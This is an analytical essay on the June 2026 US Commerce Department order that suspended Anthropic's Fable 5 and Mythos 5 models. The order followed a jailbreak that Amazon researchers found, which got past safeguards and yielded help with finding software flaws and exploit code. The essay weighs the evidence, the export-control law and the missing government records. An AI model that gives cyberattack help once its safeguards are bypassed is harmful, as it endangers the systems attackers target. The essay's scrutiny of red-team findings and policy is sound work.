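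Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based largely on unnamed sources. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

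| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic's statement |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives | Anthropic's statement; leaked letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has shut off both models for every customer | Anthropic's statement; press reports for the time |
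| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | Leaked letter; Anthropic's statement |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order | Public statements by both sides; leaked letter |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic's statement |

The two sides describe 12 June very differently. The source at Anthropic told Axios that officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. It is also unclear what the 90-minute deadline applied to, because The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* attaches it to the written order that evening instead of the earlier call.

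Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's order required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

### The evidence on each side

Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on a copy of the order that Bloomberg saw.

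The White House adviser David Sacks gave the main public defence of the order. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is fair, it was a reason to doubt that Anthropic would fix a serious flaw, but it does not show that this flaw was serious.

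The most alarming claim, from Semafor's unnamed sources, is that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That group would have been the actor that the definition of a present danger requires. But the claim is among the least supported. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations, as Nolan reports.

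Anthropic gave its first account on the night of the shutdown, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that probably no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

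Its statement of 30 June said that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this.

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of proportion to the findings. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the demonstrated ability was not unusual. Moussouris's view is more useful evidence than the letter because she had read the report, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

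### Did the jailbreak add any danger?

Anthropic addressed marginal risk by comparing Fable with weaker models. It says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from another model.

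An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. This claim and Anthropic's could both be true, because the official was talking about everything the underlying model can do, while Anthropic's tests covered only what Amazon had got out of it.

Whether Fable was dangerous therefore depends on how much more the jailbreak could have unlocked than Amazon demonstrated. A skilled attacker might have used it to reach abilities that no other public model had, or might have got nothing further. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. The company had two weeks to investigate this with Amazon and the government, but it had an obvious interest in the answer, and no outside evaluator appears to have published a test of that claim.

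Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. Anthropic is developing the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The public evidence about Fable mostly concerns the first criterion. Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act.

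The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had its abilities with fewer safeguards. An earlier dispute over who could use Mythos may explain it better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some reports named it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

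### Export controls and access over the internet

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell an individual company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A ban covering every foreign national was unprecedented.

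Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions the department cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It fits the fear Lutnick described, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered users in Britain and Japan. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

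The regulation requires an "unacceptable risk", as members of Congress put it when they asked Lutnick for the factual basis. This standard specifies no probability and is less demanding than the Benzene standard, and officials can apply it without publishing their reasoning.

It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only answers, while the model's weights stay on computers Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival might train a copy of the model on a huge number of answers. The review doubts this argument would succeed, because the rules do not count giving a foreigner in the United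 States a program's machine-readable form as an export, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

Other lawyers are more sympathetic. Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal framework at least plausible, since some of the model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. Yet in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later, and no court appears to have settled the question.

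### The decision-makers and CAISI

Lutnick signed the order, but he was probably not the main decision-maker. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent and White House officials made the decision after talking to Jassy, and that President Trump approved it. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president. It names Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders, while Lutnick was apparently less important. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

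CAISI had the relevant expertise. Transformer reports that officials briefed CAISI's director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the shutdown. Their evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, after the order took effect.

CAISI has not published its findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not say whether they reached that view before 12 June. If they did, officials either did not hear it or set it aside; otherwise, the government acted before its own specialists had finished their work. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, so CAISI's opinion would not by itself refute Amazon's finding.

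The warning travelled quickly, reaching a cabinet member the day before the order. But there is no public sign that anyone worked out how the jailbreak was likely to lead to harm before the president's advisers made up their minds.

### The terms for lifting the order

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials in Washington, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think is impossible for any current model.

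The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex listed the partners, whose foreign employees could also use the model. The department had assessed "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In export control, diversion generally means that a product reaches someone who should not have it.

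On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide but initially restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations.

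Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The classifier therefore probably improves security only if the jailbreak could have unlocked more than Amazon demonstrated.

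Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Four weeks earlier, Executive Order 14409 had set up a purely voluntary review. The administration had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

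### The case for the order

Officials had to decide when a powerful model was already available to the public. If the jailbreak had unlocked most of what Mythos could do, attackers might have broken into banks or power companies before anyone finished a proper assessment. A government can lift a suspension, but it cannot undo a data theft or the failure of a hospital's computers. When the possible loss is that large and the measure is temporary, even a fairly low probability of harm can meet the threshold for acting.

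The government may also have known things it could not tell Anthropic. For example, the NSA could have had intelligence that a foreign group was using the jailbreak, and revealing it might have exposed the source. Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, so officials had some reason to treat a gap in Fable's safeguards as serious. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, people will eventually believe it.

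This argument supports a short suspension of Fable better than it supports the order Lutnick issued. Anthropic could switch Fable off at any time, unlike a model whose weights it had published, so waiting another day would have added only one day of public risk. Testers could probably have tried Amazon's findings on other models within that day. Secret intelligence might justify a stricter measure, but no official has publicly given that as the reason for the order.

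### The case against it

The evidence that outsiders can examine is weak. It concerns one jailbreak, and Anthropic reports that much less capable models could produce the same results. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable prevents very little of the loss, which raises the decision threshold.

The order was also far broader than the concern that prompted it. Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products in China. The order cut off allies, including British hospitals that had been using Fable, according to the MP Al Carns. It barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem. It also took Mythos 5 away from companies that were using it to fix weaknesses in their own systems, some of which may have stayed vulnerable for longer as a result.

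Other developers still cannot tell what would lead to a similar order. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify one, no company could release a frontier model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order might make AI companies less open with the government. A company that finds a flaw in another's model might hesitate to report it if the likely result is a worldwide shutdown.

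Some critics suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court later blocked one of the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, while an appeals court upheld another. The dispute is a reason to want better evidence for the June order, but it does not prove that officials invented the danger.

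The objections to the order's breadth and secrecy are convincing on the public evidence, but it is much harder to judge whether officials were right to suspend Fable for even a few days.

### The missing record

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties asked Lutnick for most of the necessary information. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) contains 12 questions about the evidence, the tests, the warning to Anthropic and the criteria for restoring access. They asked for answers by 26 June and offered to meet behind closed doors if any were classified. After the government lifted the order, the Atlantic Council wrote that the public had still not seen the criteria.

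These records would help an outsider choose between the two cases:

| Record | Would support the order if | Would count against it if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of how far the jailbreak reached | It unlocked abilities that no other public model had | It unlocked only what other models already offered |
| Intelligence on foreign use | A hostile group was already using the jailbreak | Officials had only an unsupported suspicion |
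| CAISI's results from before 12 June | They showed a serious gap in the safeguards | The safeguards held up and officials knew it |
| Notes of the calls on 12 June | Anthropic refused a reasonable fix after officials explained the danger | Officials set a deadline without explaining the danger |
| The criteria for imposing and lifting the order | Officials had them beforehand and applied them to every developer | Officials wrote them afterwards, or had none |

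The government would not have to publish all of this. The details of the jailbreak could help attackers, and the intelligence might reveal its source. Members of Congress or independent experts with security clearances could read the secret parts and publish their conclusions. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could at least explain what kind of threat it saw, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models are likely to face the same treatment. The government could start with CAISI's results, since CAISI staff seem to have tested the model before the shutdown.
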